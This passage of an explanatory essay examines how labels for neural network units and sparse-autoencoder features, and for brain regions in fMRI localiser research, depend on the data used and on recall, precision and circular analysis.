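BERT does seem to have some global directions. For each neuron, the researchers sorted a dataset's sentences into five groups by activation and counted how often common words appeared in each group. In a single dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, but fewer than one in ten of the trends found in one dataset appeared in all of them.

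### The same neurons in two photo collections

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem in a model that classifies photographs of places. They labelled its neurons with NetDissect, a method that needs photos in which people have marked the objects. NetDissect uses the Jaccard index to score the overlap between the area where a neuron is highly active and the area that each kind of object occupies (the area they share divided by the total area they cover).

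The neuron gets the name of the object with the highest overlap, provided this exceeds 0.04. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 neurons twice, with photos from two collections called ADE20k and Pascal. They put the number of neurons with very different labels at 60 in one count and 69 in another. These are three of them:

| Neuron | Label | Overlap in ADE20k | Overlap in Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
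| 239 | Pool table (from ADE20k) | 0.069 | 0.000 |
| 239 | Horse (from Pascal) | 0.011 | 0.171 |
| 257 | Tent (from ADE20k) | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| 257 | Bus (from Pascal) | 0.000 | 0.279 |
| 446 | Pool table (from ADE20k) | 0.193 | 0.006 |
| 446 | Television (from Pascal) | 0.000 | 0.086 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that polysemanticity is not the main reason these neurons get different labels from the two collections. If neuron 239 responded to both pool tables and horses, "horse" should also score well in ADE20k, and it doesn't. For 62 of the 69 neurons, the label from one collection scored below 0.04 in the other. The conclusion is reasonable but not decisive, because an object can also score low by being rare. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal photos and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Even a neuron that responded to every dog would have little overlap with dogs in ADE20k if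 it was also active elsewhere.

Directions can also depend on the collection. The researchers used each collection to find one direction for each of 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "rock". The directions separated photos with the concept from photos without it fairly well, but the two directions for the same concept were almost unrelated. Their average cosine similarity was below 0.1, where 1 would mean identical directions.

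"Natural data" therefore covers several distributions. Quora questions, Wikipedia and novels are all natural text, and both photo collections show real scenes. A component's natural share also varies between datasets, because it depends on how often each of the component's functions comes up. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using data similar to what the model was trained on. If someone wants to rely on a label in deployment, data similar to what users send seems a better choice.

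### Recall and precision

Even within one dataset, reading the strongest activations tests only half of what a label implies. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat a label as a prediction of when a unit will be active, and point out that this check measures recall but not precision:

recall = inputs that fit the label and activate the unit ÷ all inputs that activate the unit

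precision = inputs that fit the label and activate the unit ÷ all inputs that fit the label

(The two terms swap places if one thinks of the unit as a detector for the concept in its label.)

For example, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) mentions a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every use of "stop" nevertheless got a high automated score. Suppose that 10,000 passages give these invented counts:

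| | Unit active | Unit inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage contains "stop" | 38 | 162 | 200 |
| Passage doesn't contain "stop" | 2 | 9,798 | 9,800 |
| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

Recall is 38 ÷ 40, or 95%, and precision is 38 ÷ 200, or 19%. Someone who reads only the passages that activate the unit will find the label right in 38 of 40 cases, and will never see the 162 passages that contain "stop" but don't activate the unit. Accuracy is also misleadingly high, at 98.4%, because most passages neither contain "stop" nor activate the unit. The overlap score from the photo study would be only 38 ÷ 202, or 19%.

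A monitor that uses a feature labelled "harmful requests" will miss many harmful requests if the label has low precision, because the feature is inactive on them. If the label has low recall, the monitor will raise false alarms, because the feature is often active on harmless text.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of label quality. They made good labels worse, either by removing half of the inputs that a label covered or by adding as many wrong ones at random, and checked whether the score fell. Only five measures passed both tests, including the overlap score and correlation. Recall never fell when they added wrong inputs. In the same test, correlation fell for 99.9% of units when they sampled inputs evenly, but for only 60% when half of the sample was the inputs with the strongest activations. Earlier automated studies often used such mixed samples.

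### Labels at weak activations

Current tests of sparse-feature labels include some random text, but often little text that activates the feature weakly. In *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests, a language model reads a feature's label and 14 passages of web text, then predicts which passages activate the feature. Ten passages are random, two are those that activate the feature most strongly, and two are sampled in a way that favours strong activations. If the random passages are all inactive, always answering "inactive" would be right 71% of the time.

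Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used a more demanding test, with 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range. Labels written from the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive text than labels written from the whole range. But their accuracy fell faster as activations got weaker. Two features show that neither way of choosing examples is always better (guessing would score about 0.5):

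| Feature | Label from the strongest examples | Label from the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Buffers | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Food | 0.89 | 0.54 |

The strongest examples for the first feature were about buffers in the ordinary sense, while examples from the whole range also included "buff" and "Buffy". For the second feature, the pattern was hard to see in the wider sample, and the language model wrote a vague description about prepositions and articles.

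Weak activations still carry some meaning. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested features without using labels, by trying to pick out the one passage in five that did not activate a feature. The other four passages all came from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. Across 56 features of a small model, they were right 65% of the time overall and 78% at the strongest activations, while guessing would be right 20% of the time. Their accuracy was lower at the weakest activations but still well above chance.

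They also gave a language model five passages that all activated the feature. When four were from the strongest tenth of activations and one was from the weakest, the model identified the odd one out 51% of the time. So weakly activating text often looks different from strongly activating text, and a label based on the strongest examples may not describe the weaker ones.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, reports the same decline. The study's best-known feature is strongly active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The paper describes this as less important because the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. A weak activation does have less effect on its own, but weak activations could still account for a large part of a feature's total effect if they are much more common. The decline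 may also depend on how researchers obtain the features. Transcoders, for example, learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), their labels stayed more accurate at weak activations than those of sparse autoencoders.

Changing the dataset had little effect on the scores. Paulo and colleagues got a median score of 0.74 with RedPajama, a collection of web text, and 0.76 with the Pile, which was closer to the data used to train the autoencoder. But 15% of the features were never active in ten million tokens of RedPajama, compared with 1% in the Pile, and a feature that is never active can't get a label or a score. Each set of labels also appears to have been written and scored on the same collection, so the comparison doesn't show whether a label from one holds in the other.

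### Matching text that leaves the feature inactive

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured something close to precision in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the feature. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

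The new texts seem to have been fair tests. Human judges rated 79% of those that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, and gave the same rating to 83% of those that did activate it. Only about 6% of the well-scored features did this badly, which is fairly encouraging. But the rate among all features could be higher, since Tian and colleagues had already excluded most of the features they sampled for being rare or for becoming inactive when the passage was shortened. Autoencoders with more features also did worse on average.

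Some published labels don't accurately describe what activates a feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examined labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. One feature had a label about web development instructions, but texts written to fit the label didn't activate it at all. Another was labelled "third-person singular verbs", but it was activated by the word "Hates" in film titles.

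Random text that leaves a feature inactive rarely exposes a label that is too broad, because it seldom contains anything close to the labelled concept. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) searched for sentences that resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive, and found that these disproved labels more effectively. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise supplements random inactive text with harder cases that activate a similar feature. It also draws active examples from each quarter of the feature's activation range.

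### Features that depend on the training text

The dataset can affect sparse features themselves as well as their labels. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) trained autoencoders with 16,384 features each on different selections of text. It then compared pairs of autoencoders on the same examples, counting two features as a match if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.7. Between 22% and 49% of features had a match in one of the two models it studied, and between 29% and 61% in the other. Differences in the text may not explain all of the mismatch, because a model's activations may allow several equally good sets of features.

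A good label score doesn't show that training found something real, either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an average label score of 0.90 for trained autoencoders and 0.87 for random baselines, which resembles the result for random directions in BERT. The test by Paulo and colleagues separated trained autoencoders from random ones much better, with a median score of 0.54 for an autoencoder with random weights. The two studies used different baselines, though, so the stricter test may not fully explain the better separation.

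Researchers can avoid choosing a dataset by reading labels from the model's weights. Liu and Deng calculated which output tokens each feature makes more likely. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features made a coherent group of tokens more likely, such as "frozen", "freezer" and "ice", though that share depends on their thresholds. They then ablated some such features in the larger Gemma model and in Llama-3.1-8B. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer, this changed the logit of the feature's top token more than ablating another feature active at the same position. But they ran the ablations on the text that activated each feature most strongly, so the result doesn't show how much the features matter when weakly active.

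## What was the dispute over functional localisers in brain imaging?

Neuroscientists also name brain regions after short tests with simple stimuli. Since the 1990s they have used brief scans to find regions that respond to faces, places or bodies, and have given them names such as "face area" and "place area". In 2006 two groups of researchers argued over this method in the journal *NeuroImage*. Both accepted that some patches of the brain respond more to faces than to objects, but they disagreed about how to find such a patch and what its response shows.

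### How a localiser works

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in the activity of nearby neurons. A scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, typically about 100,000 of them, and gives one signal for each. A single voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. The size of the signal means little by itself, so researchers compare two conditions:

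selectivity = response to the condition of interest − response to the control condition

A functional localiser is a short comparison of this kind, which researchers run to find a region in one person's brain. The best-known example is for the fusiform face area (FFA), a patch on the underside of the brain that responds more to faces than to objects. The procedure has three steps:

1. The participant watches blocks of faces and blocks of objects. In *Implicit Multisensory Associations Influence Voice Recognition* (2006), this took four and a half minutes, with 30-second blocks and a new picture every 0.6 seconds.
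2. For each voxel in the relevant part of the brain, the researcher subtracts the response to objects from the response to faces, and keeps the voxels where the difference is clear. These voxels are the participant's functional region of interest, or fROI.
3. The participant does the main experiment, perhaps with familiar and unfamiliar faces. The researcher averages the signal over the fROI and compares the conditions.

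*Properties of face localizer activations and their application* (2019) found that the choice of control condition strongly affects which regions count as face-selective. Using landscapes as the control, for example, exaggerates the selectivity of a region further back in the brain. A region can also pass the test without being activated by faces, if faces suppress its activity less than the control pictures do. The label "face area" therefore describes a region's response to faces relative to a particular control.

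### The case for localisers

Brains differ slightly in shape, so researchers usually fit each one to a standard template and compare the same coordinates across people. But even the primary visual cortex, which lies along the same fold in everyone, ends up at different coordinates in different people. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, compare the problem to sampling the Gulf Stream, which can leave the American coast up to a hundred kilometres further north or south at different times. A ship has to find the current by its temperature before sampling it. If researchers instead use average coordinates to locate the fusiform face area (FFA), they include some neighbouring tissue in some or all participants, and the region looks less selective for faces than it is.

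A second advantage is that a researcher who has already chosen a region needs to run far fewer tests. With 50,000 voxels and the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about 2,500 false positives. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each voxel would need a p-value below 0.000001. With five regions, the threshold would be 0.01. Many researchers evidently found such corrections too severe. Saxe and colleagues cite a database in which 49% of the 1,705 articles that reported a p-value for a brain location reported only uncorrected values.

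They illustrate the gain with a brain region that responds to pictures of bodies. It responds slightly more to body parts shown as we see other people's than as we see our own. A whole-brain analysis of twelve people missed this difference, but averaging over each person's fROI revealed it. Another laboratory found the same effect with different pictures and a different scanner.

Their argument about names is more modest than the names might suggest. An fROI can serve as a landmark, or as a convenient place to test a hypothesis, without being a real unit of the brain. Some fROIs in the frontal and parietal lobes responded during so many tasks that the researchers who studied them argued against treating them as units. Saxe and colleagues thought that at least a few regions, including the FFA, were real units, but that researchers had to establish this for each region separately.

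They therefore describe a name as "a tool, not a conclusion". It lets people in different laboratories discuss the same region, even if its borders are as vague as those of Mount Fuji. They admit that a wrong name can do lasting harm, as when misleading names for parts of the bird brain led to years of confusion and eventually to conferences about what to call them.

### Does averaging hide differences within a region?

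In *A critique of functional localisers* (2006), Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues argued that separate localiser scans can be unnecessary and sometimes give a biased picture of how the brain is organised. One of their objections was that averaging across a functional region of interest (fROI) can hide differences between its voxels. If half the voxels respond to faces with a strength of 4 and the other half don't respond, the average is 2, although no voxel responds at that strength.

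Saxe and colleagues replied that researchers don't have to assume a region is uniform, and that those who use fROIs had been among the first to look for finer structure. In the FFA, for instance, the pattern of activity across voxels distinguished faces from other things but not bottles from shoes. They also pointed out that analysing single voxels still involves averaging, because each voxel is an average over many neurons.

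Friston and Henson (2006) replied to the defence in *Commentary on* that their concern was the calculation, whatever anybody assumes. They argued that an average gives an unbiased estimate of the activation only if the response is the same throughout the region. This is too strong if the question is about the region as a whole, since 2 is the correct average in the example, but it is right if someone goes on to describe what the voxels or neurons in the region do.

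Friston and colleagues preferred other summaries, such as a weighted average that follows the voxels' main shared pattern of activity. Saxe and colleagues warned that such an average might represent only a small part of the region, possibly a different part in each person. No single number can describe a mixed region well, so a researcher who suspects a mixture has to look at the voxels separately.

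### Can one region show that an effect is specific?

Friston and colleagues argued that a single functional region of interest (fROI) can't show that an effect is specific to one place. If the fusiform face area (FFA) responds more in one condition than another, the whole brain may be responding more, or the FFA may be at the edge of a larger activation centred nearby.

Saxe and colleagues agreed, and recommended measuring several fROIs or adding a whole-brain analysis. The study of body parts also measured two neighbouring regions, one that responds to motion and one that responds to the shapes of objects. Both responded strongly to bodies, but neither responded differently to the two viewpoints. This is good evidence that the effect was not general to that part of the brain, though it doesn't rule out the same effect in some distant region.

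Friston and Henson thought this concession removed the need for a separate method, since a whole-brain analysis amounts to doing every possible fROI analysis at once. They also thought the name had narrowed people's attention. The usual comparison of faces with objects also finds face-responsive regions in the occipital and superior temporal cortex, but a non-expert asked where the brain processes faces will typically answer "the FFA". This may be partly because many early studies placed a detector over the back of the head, where it was less sensitive to regions further forward.

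They dismissed the argument about statistical power as "nonsense". Power depends on how much of the brain a researcher searches, and ordinary whole-brain software can apply a mild correction to one small volume and a severe one to the rest. They were right that the gain in power comes from choosing a region in advance, by whatever method. Saxe and colleagues had already said that regions defined by anatomy offer the same benefit, so their case for a localiser rests more on the variation in position than on power.

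Friston and Henson accepted that position varies between people, but argued that researchers could analyse each brain separately and report where its strongest response was, instead of averaging over an fROI. This would also reveal variation that fROIs can hide. If some people responded to faces in one region and others in an anatomically distinct one, researchers who called both regions "the FFA" might not notice the difference.

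### Does selectivity depend on the context?

The remaining objection was that researchers measure selectivity in a separate localiser and then assume it is the same in the main experiment. Friston and Henson gave the example of a localiser in which people compare each picture with an earlier one, followed by a main experiment with a different task. The two tasks may involve different mental processes, so a voxel that responds selectively to faces during one may not do so during the other.

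An invented example shows what can go wrong. These are the responses of one region to faces and objects, first when the participant merely looks at the pictures and then when the participant has to remember them:

| | Passive viewing | Memory task |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 3 | 2 |
| Objects | 1 | 1.8 |
| Selectivity (faces − objects) | 2 | 0.2 |

The selectivity nearly disappears in the memory task. Statisticians call such a change an interaction:

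interaction = (3 − 1) − (2 − 1.8) = 1.8

A localiser with passive viewing measures only the left-hand column. The region has a selectivity of 2 there, so the researcher calls it a face area. Suppose the main experiment uses only faces, in the memory task, and the region responds with a strength of 2. Objects would have evoked 1.8 in that task, but neither scan measured this. The researcher could compare the 2 with the response of 1 that objects evoked in the localiser, and wrongly conclude that the region clearly prefers faces during the memory task.

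Averages can also hide the change. The region's mean response is 2 in passive viewing and 1.9 in the memory task, so the task seems to make almost no difference. The selectivity averaged over both tasks is 1.1, far from its value in either one.

Measuring the interaction requires a factorial design, which includes all four combinations. Friston and colleagues describe a localiser as data from a factorial design with some of the combinations removed. They wanted researchers to put the comparison of faces and objects inside the main experiment and cross it with the other conditions. Researchers would then look for task effects at the voxels that respond more to faces than to objects.

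Saxe and colleagues agreed that this is the best design for studying how several factors combine, but objected that it can add conditions of no interest and leave less time for the important ones. With 40 minutes of scanning, two conditions get 20 minutes each and four get 10, which makes each condition's average about 40% noisier. This drawback is limited, because a comparison of all faces with all objects still uses the full 40 minutes. Friston and Henson added that analysing all the data together gives a better estimate of the noise.

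The critics were right in principle about context, because no analysis of the passive run can recover the missing column. But only an experiment can show whether selectivity usually changes as much as it does in the example.

### Why independent data still matter

Researchers who use a factorial design still have to choose voxels, and Saxe and colleagues worried about those who choose them with the same data they later report. In one version, which they call "voxel-sniffing", a researcher predicts that a region will respond more to one task than to another, searches the area for the voxel with the largest difference, and then presents that voxel's response as the result.

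Suppose that eight voxels have no preference for faces at all. Because of noise, the measured difference between faces and objects varies from voxel to voxel and from one run to the next:

| Voxel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 | −1.1 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Run 2 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

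A researcher who uses run 1 to pick the two most face-selective voxels gets voxels 1 and 3. Their average selectivity is 1.1 on run 1 but 0.05 on run 2. The 1.1 came entirely from choosing voxels in which the noise happened to favour faces.

The effect grows with the number of voxels to choose from. Among 100,000 voxels of pure noise, about 100 would pass an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001, and their average estimated effect would be more than three standard errors above zero.

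Friston and Henson replied that researchers should choose voxels by one effect and test a different one, such as the difference between tasks, and never test the effect they used to choose the voxels. If the noise in the two effects is unrelated, the choice of voxels can't bias the test. They compared this to the sum and difference of two independent numbers, which are unrelated even though both come from the same pair.

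That is only true under a condition. If A and B are independent measurements:

covariance of (A + B) and (A − B) = variance of A − variance of B

The covariance is zero only if both measurements are equally noisy. If there are fewer data for B, voxels with a large total will often be ones where noise has raised B, so the difference A − B will come out too low (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, 2009). Even in a balanced design, small biases can remain because the noise in fMRI is correlated over time.

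In the example with faces and objects, suppose a researcher picks voxels by their selectivity in passive viewing and uses the same data to calculate the interaction. Noise in the passive-viewing data then affects both the choice of voxels and the calculation, so the interaction will look larger than it is. Picking voxels by their selectivity over both tasks together largely avoids this if the design is balanced, but the selectivity itself will still look too large unless the researcher measures it again on new data.

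This is why Saxe and colleagues still wanted a separate localiser alongside a factorial design. Their example is a 1998 study of the parahippocampal place area, a region that responds to scenes. The researchers located the region in one experiment, then used a second to measure its response to furnished rooms, the same rooms without furniture, and the furniture without the rooms. It responded as strongly to empty rooms as to furnished ones, which suggested that the layout of a space was enough to explain its response. If the researchers had taken the response to furnished rooms from the first experiment, it might have been too high to compare fairly with the others.

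Friston and Henson objected that splitting the data wastes some of it. This is true, but researchers can reduce the loss with cross-validation. They use one part of the data to choose voxels and another to measure the responses of those voxels, then repeat with the parts exchanged.

### How common was circular analysis?

Kriegeskorte and colleagues call this mistake circular analysis, or "double dipping". They read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 (42%). Another 20 gave too little information to judge. In some of the 57, the distortion may have been slight or irrelevant to the main claims, so they didn't conclude that those claims were wrong in every paper.

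They showed how large it can be with scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each was animate or whether it was pleasant. They selected voxels using all the data, then trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It did equally well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

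When the researchers repeated the voxel selection without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%, still above chance, but accuracy for the task fell to chance. The original analysis had therefore exaggerated the effect of object kind and produced a spurious effect of task. Keeping separate training and test sets had not prevented this, because the researchers had already used the test set to choose the voxels.

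Circularity can also distort results for a region that really exists. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues created a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located it with the comparison A − D, using a strict correction for multiple tests, and then compared A with B on the same data. They found a significant difference at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, when a correct test would have found one in about five.

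A separate localiser run prevents this error, but it does not show whether selectivity changes with context. In the example, new data from passive viewing would give an unbiased estimate of the selectivity of 2 but would not reveal the 0.2 in the other task. Researchers need data from that task as well as data they have not used to select the voxels.

### From an active region to a mental process

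Naming a region after a function also encourages reverse inference, Poldrack's term in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) for inferring a mental process from activity in a region. An experiment usually shows that a region becomes active when people perform a certain process, but other processes may activate it too. Activity in the "face area" therefore doesn't establish that a person is seeing or imagining a face.

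Poldrack found such reasoning in many discussions of results. For example, researchers scanned rats and found more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, when the animals suckled pups than when they received cocaine. They concluded that suckling was more rewarding. That would follow only if little besides reward activated the striatum.

To estimate how much a reverse inference is worth, Poldrack searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in a 20-millimetre cube in Broca's area, a region that people commonly associate with language:

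| | Language studied | Language not studied |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5%. The ratio of the two percentages, called the Bayes factor, measures how far activity should change one's mind:

odds of language after seeing activity = odds before × (19.1% ÷ 8.5%) ≈ odds before × 2.3

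Someone who began with a 50% belief that a task involved language should raise it to 69%, while someone who began at 20% should raise it only to about 36%. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence.

Smaller regions gave stronger evidence, with a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube and 1.7 for a 40-millimetre one. Broca's area, as researchers often define it, has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so many inferences from it are probably weak.

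These figures are rough, as Poldrack acknowledges, because the database sorts experiments into very broad categories. People might silently name things during a task that the database doesn't class as language, which would make the region look less selective than it is. Even so, the method shows that a localiser leaves out information that a reverse inference needs. Comparing faces with objects shows that a region prefers faces to objects, but not how it responds to everything else the person might be doing. In the memory task of the invented example, a response of about 2 would be almost no evidence that the person was looking at a face.

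The same requirement applies outside the laboratory. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025), which discusses legal and ethical uses, points out that a pattern of brain activity seen in people who report anxiety can reveal anxiety only if other mental states don't produce the same pattern. Researchers have tried to address this by training a computer to recognise mental processes from the results of many studies. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* (2022) describes reverse inference in this way as a hope.

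### Did functional regions of interest disappear?

Friston and Henson predicted that fROIs would disappear, because the questions fROIs address are "fundamentally limited" and researchers were turning to high-resolution scans and fine patterns of activity. Their immediate complaint was that the method was becoming compulsory. A journal had recently rejected one of Friston's papers after a reviewer wrote that the data deserved "the ROI approach that is now standard in the field".

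The method was still in use nearly two decades later. For *Robust memory of face moral values is encoded in the human caudate* (2024), people passively watched faces, objects and scrambled versions of both in a separate run. The researchers then located the FFA by comparing responses to faces with responses to scrambled faces. That comparison alone doesn't show that a voxel responds more to faces than to other objects, so the name "FFA" now covers regions found with different tests. Some critics still doubt the region itself, and *The Failure of Blobology* (2022) calls the FFA "dubious".

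Researchers have also developed the method in ways that answer some of the old objections. Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions*, locate 14 kinds of region in 14 minutes of scanning. Saxe and Kanwisher are co-authors, so the paper comes from one side of the dispute, but it uses the kind of crossed design the other side recommended. Participants watch videos of faces, scenes, bodies, objects or words while doing unrelated tasks on five kinds of sound, such as stories and arithmetic problems. Each kind of video appears equally often with each kind of sound.

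The fROI is the most selective 10% of voxels within an area where anatomy and earlier studies suggest the region lies. Limiting the search to that area makes it harder for two distant regions to be given the same name. The researchers choose the voxels using some runs and measure their responses in others, which avoids circularity. They found that selectivity was weak when they included every voxel in the area, which supports the old argument for locating regions in each person individually.

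In 20 participants, almost every region responded more to its preferred condition than to any other. The visual regions did so even though participants were concentrating on the sounds. Five pilot participants came back to watch the videos without any sounds, and their visual regions showed no clear increase in selectivity. Selectivity in these regions therefore seems to persist through at least one large change of task, unlike in the invented example. But the results for each kind of video are averaged over all the sounds, so they could miss a change from one listening task to another. Ignoring a video is also a different context from remembering or judging what is in it.

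The choice of stimuli still mattered. Marvi and colleagues compared their localiser with standard ones, most of which used still pictures or written text. The voxels the two methods picked were about equally selective when tested on the same material. But the two sets of voxels overlapped less than sets picked by the same method on different runs, and the strength of the preference in some regions depended on the stimuli used to measure it. At a strict threshold, the new localiser found a face region at the back of the brain in 12 of the 20 participants, while the standard one found it in all 20.

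Another result limits how broadly the label "multiple demand" applies. Researchers gave these brain regions that label because they respond during many kinds of difficult task. In this study, the regions responded strongly to mental arithmetic but barely at all to the tasks with stories and speech sounds, even though those tasks were at least as hard.

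## Did brain areas named with simple stimuli keep their function under natural viewing?

Localiser tests usually show one face or object at a time, whereas an ordinary scene mixes faces, objects, colours and edges. Regions named after faces, places and bodies have still kept those labels in large tests with natural photographs. Other labels needed revision, because regions known for responding to colour turned out to respond more to food, and tests with simple patterns missed much of what neurons in the primary visual cortex do in natural scenes.

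### Searching for a counterexample

The label "face area" would be in trouble if something other than a face activated the region most strongly. Nobody can look at millions of pictures in a scanner, so Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021), in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, built models to predict the responses. They studied the fusiform face area (FFA), the parahippocampal place area and the extrastriate body area, which responds to bodies:

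1. They located the three regions in four people with a localiser, then recorded the responses to 185 natural images, showing each image at least 20 times.
2. They ran the same images through an artificial neural network that recognises objects, and fitted a weighted sum of its activations to each region's average response.
3. They used these weights to predict the responses to about 3.5 million photographs, and inspected the photographs with the highest predictions.

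The model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.82 with the measured responses, even for people and images not used to fit it. Professors who had published extensively on this part of the brain did slightly worse, at 0.77. Among images of a single kind, such as faces, the model's correlation was only 0.39 and the professors' was 0.23.

For each region, all of the top 5,000 photographs belonged to the expected category, and so did a sample of 200 from the top 100,000. One of the databases contained only faces, which could have displaced other photographs from the top ranks. But when the researchers excluded it, the FFA's top 5,000 photographs still all contained faces. A similar check supported the result for the place area.

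The search gave the opposite result for units in AlexNet, an older image-recognition network. The researchers picked these "face units" because they responded more to faces than to bodies, scenes or objects in stills from the same localiser, but 85% of the photographs with the highest predicted responses were not faces. A component can therefore pass a localiser even if its label is wrong for natural images.

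The study's main weakness is that the responses to the 3.5 million photographs are predictions. Ratan Murty and colleagues planned to scan people viewing any exceptions, but found none. The search would have missed any feature that a region responds to but the network doesn't represent. The researchers also expect the models to do poorly on line drawings and other abstract images. The search covers only the strongest responses, as does the usual way of labelling neurons in language models. It shows that faces activate the FFA most, but not what the region's weaker responses to other things contribute.

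Researchers found independent support by breaking down the brain's responses to thousands of photographs into a few main components, without specifying what the components should represent. They found components selective for faces, places, bodies and words, and an unexpected one for food.

### Colour regions that prefer food

The food component lies in brain regions already known for their response to colour. Pennock, Racey and colleagues, in *Color-biased regions in the ventral visual pathway are food-selective*, studied these regions with the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains high-resolution brain scans of eight people. Each person viewed photographs in up to 30,000 trials over more than 30 sessions.

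They first looked for voxels that responded more to photographs with more saturated colours. These formed two bands in each half of the brain, one on either side of the FFA. The photographs that activated the bands most showed bananas, doughnuts and pizzas, but also clocks and stop signs, and they tended to have warm colours. To separate these possibilities, Pennock and colleagues scored every photograph on six properties, including its saturation, the warmth of its colours and the area that food and circular objects took up. They then fitted all six properties to each voxel's responses at once, and recorded which had the largest weight:

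| Band | Voxels where food had the largest weight | Voxels where saturation did |
|---|---|---|
| Left, inner | 78% | 4% |
| Left, outer | 92% | 0.6% |
| Right, inner | 69% | 7% |
| Right, outer | 92% | 2% |

The analysis included only voxels that responded to saturation. This selection favoured colour, but food still had the largest weight in most of the voxels.

The old label, "colour-biased", correctly described what the regions respond to, since more saturated photographs still evoked a somewhat stronger response when Pennock and colleagues took food into account. It would have been wrong as a claim about the regions' main role. An earlier study that mapped the regions had shown people no food, so it could not have found the stronger preference for food.

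The label "food-selective" may also need revising. The six properties together explained only 11% to 15% of the variation in a band's average response from one photograph to the next. Some of the rest must be noise in the scans, but some could come from properties that nobody scored. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* proposes one such property, arguing that these responses reflect food as something people pick up and bring towards themselves. It points out that none of the three studies that found food selectivity in the Natural Scenes Dataset reported on selectivity for tools, although the photographs include scissors and cutlery.

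*Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, one of those three studies, did rule out several other explanations. The preference for food remained when the researchers removed photographs of things within arm's reach, and neither the real size of the objects nor how strongly they attract attention explained it well. In a separate experiment, greyscale pictures of isolated food activated similar regions, so colour can't fully explain the preference. Removing the close-up views doesn't rule out graspability as the explanation, though, because a banana across the room is still graspable. *Food-Specific Areas in Primate Inferotemporal Cortex* reports three food-selective regions in macaques, which the researchers found by comparing pictures of food with matched pictures of other things. How well that supports the label depends on whether the other things were equally graspable.

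### Why correlated features mislead

In natural scenes, features tend to occur together. Food is often colourful, and it often sits on a round plate. A region that responds to one of these features will therefore seem to respond to the others too. Suppose that a region responds to any photograph of food with a strength of 2, ignores everything else and is completely insensitive to colour. A researcher shows it 1,000 photographs:

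| | Colourful | Dull |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 70 photographs, response 2 | 30 photographs, response 2 |
| No food | 270 photographs, response 0 | 630 photographs, response 0 |
| Average response | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The region responds equally to colourful and dull photographs of food, and equally to colourful and dull scenes without food. It looks like a colour region only when the food and non-food photographs are pooled, because it then responds on average 4.5 times as strongly to colourful photographs as to dull ones.

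Pennock and colleagues compared groups of photographs with and without food that had the same distribution of saturation, so they could tell that both food and colour mattered. But researchers can only hold constant the features that somebody has marked in the photographs. The dataset marks food but not plates, so Pennock and colleagues could not fully separate food from round shapes. More photographs of the same sort would not have solved this.

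### Face neurons in films and during free viewing

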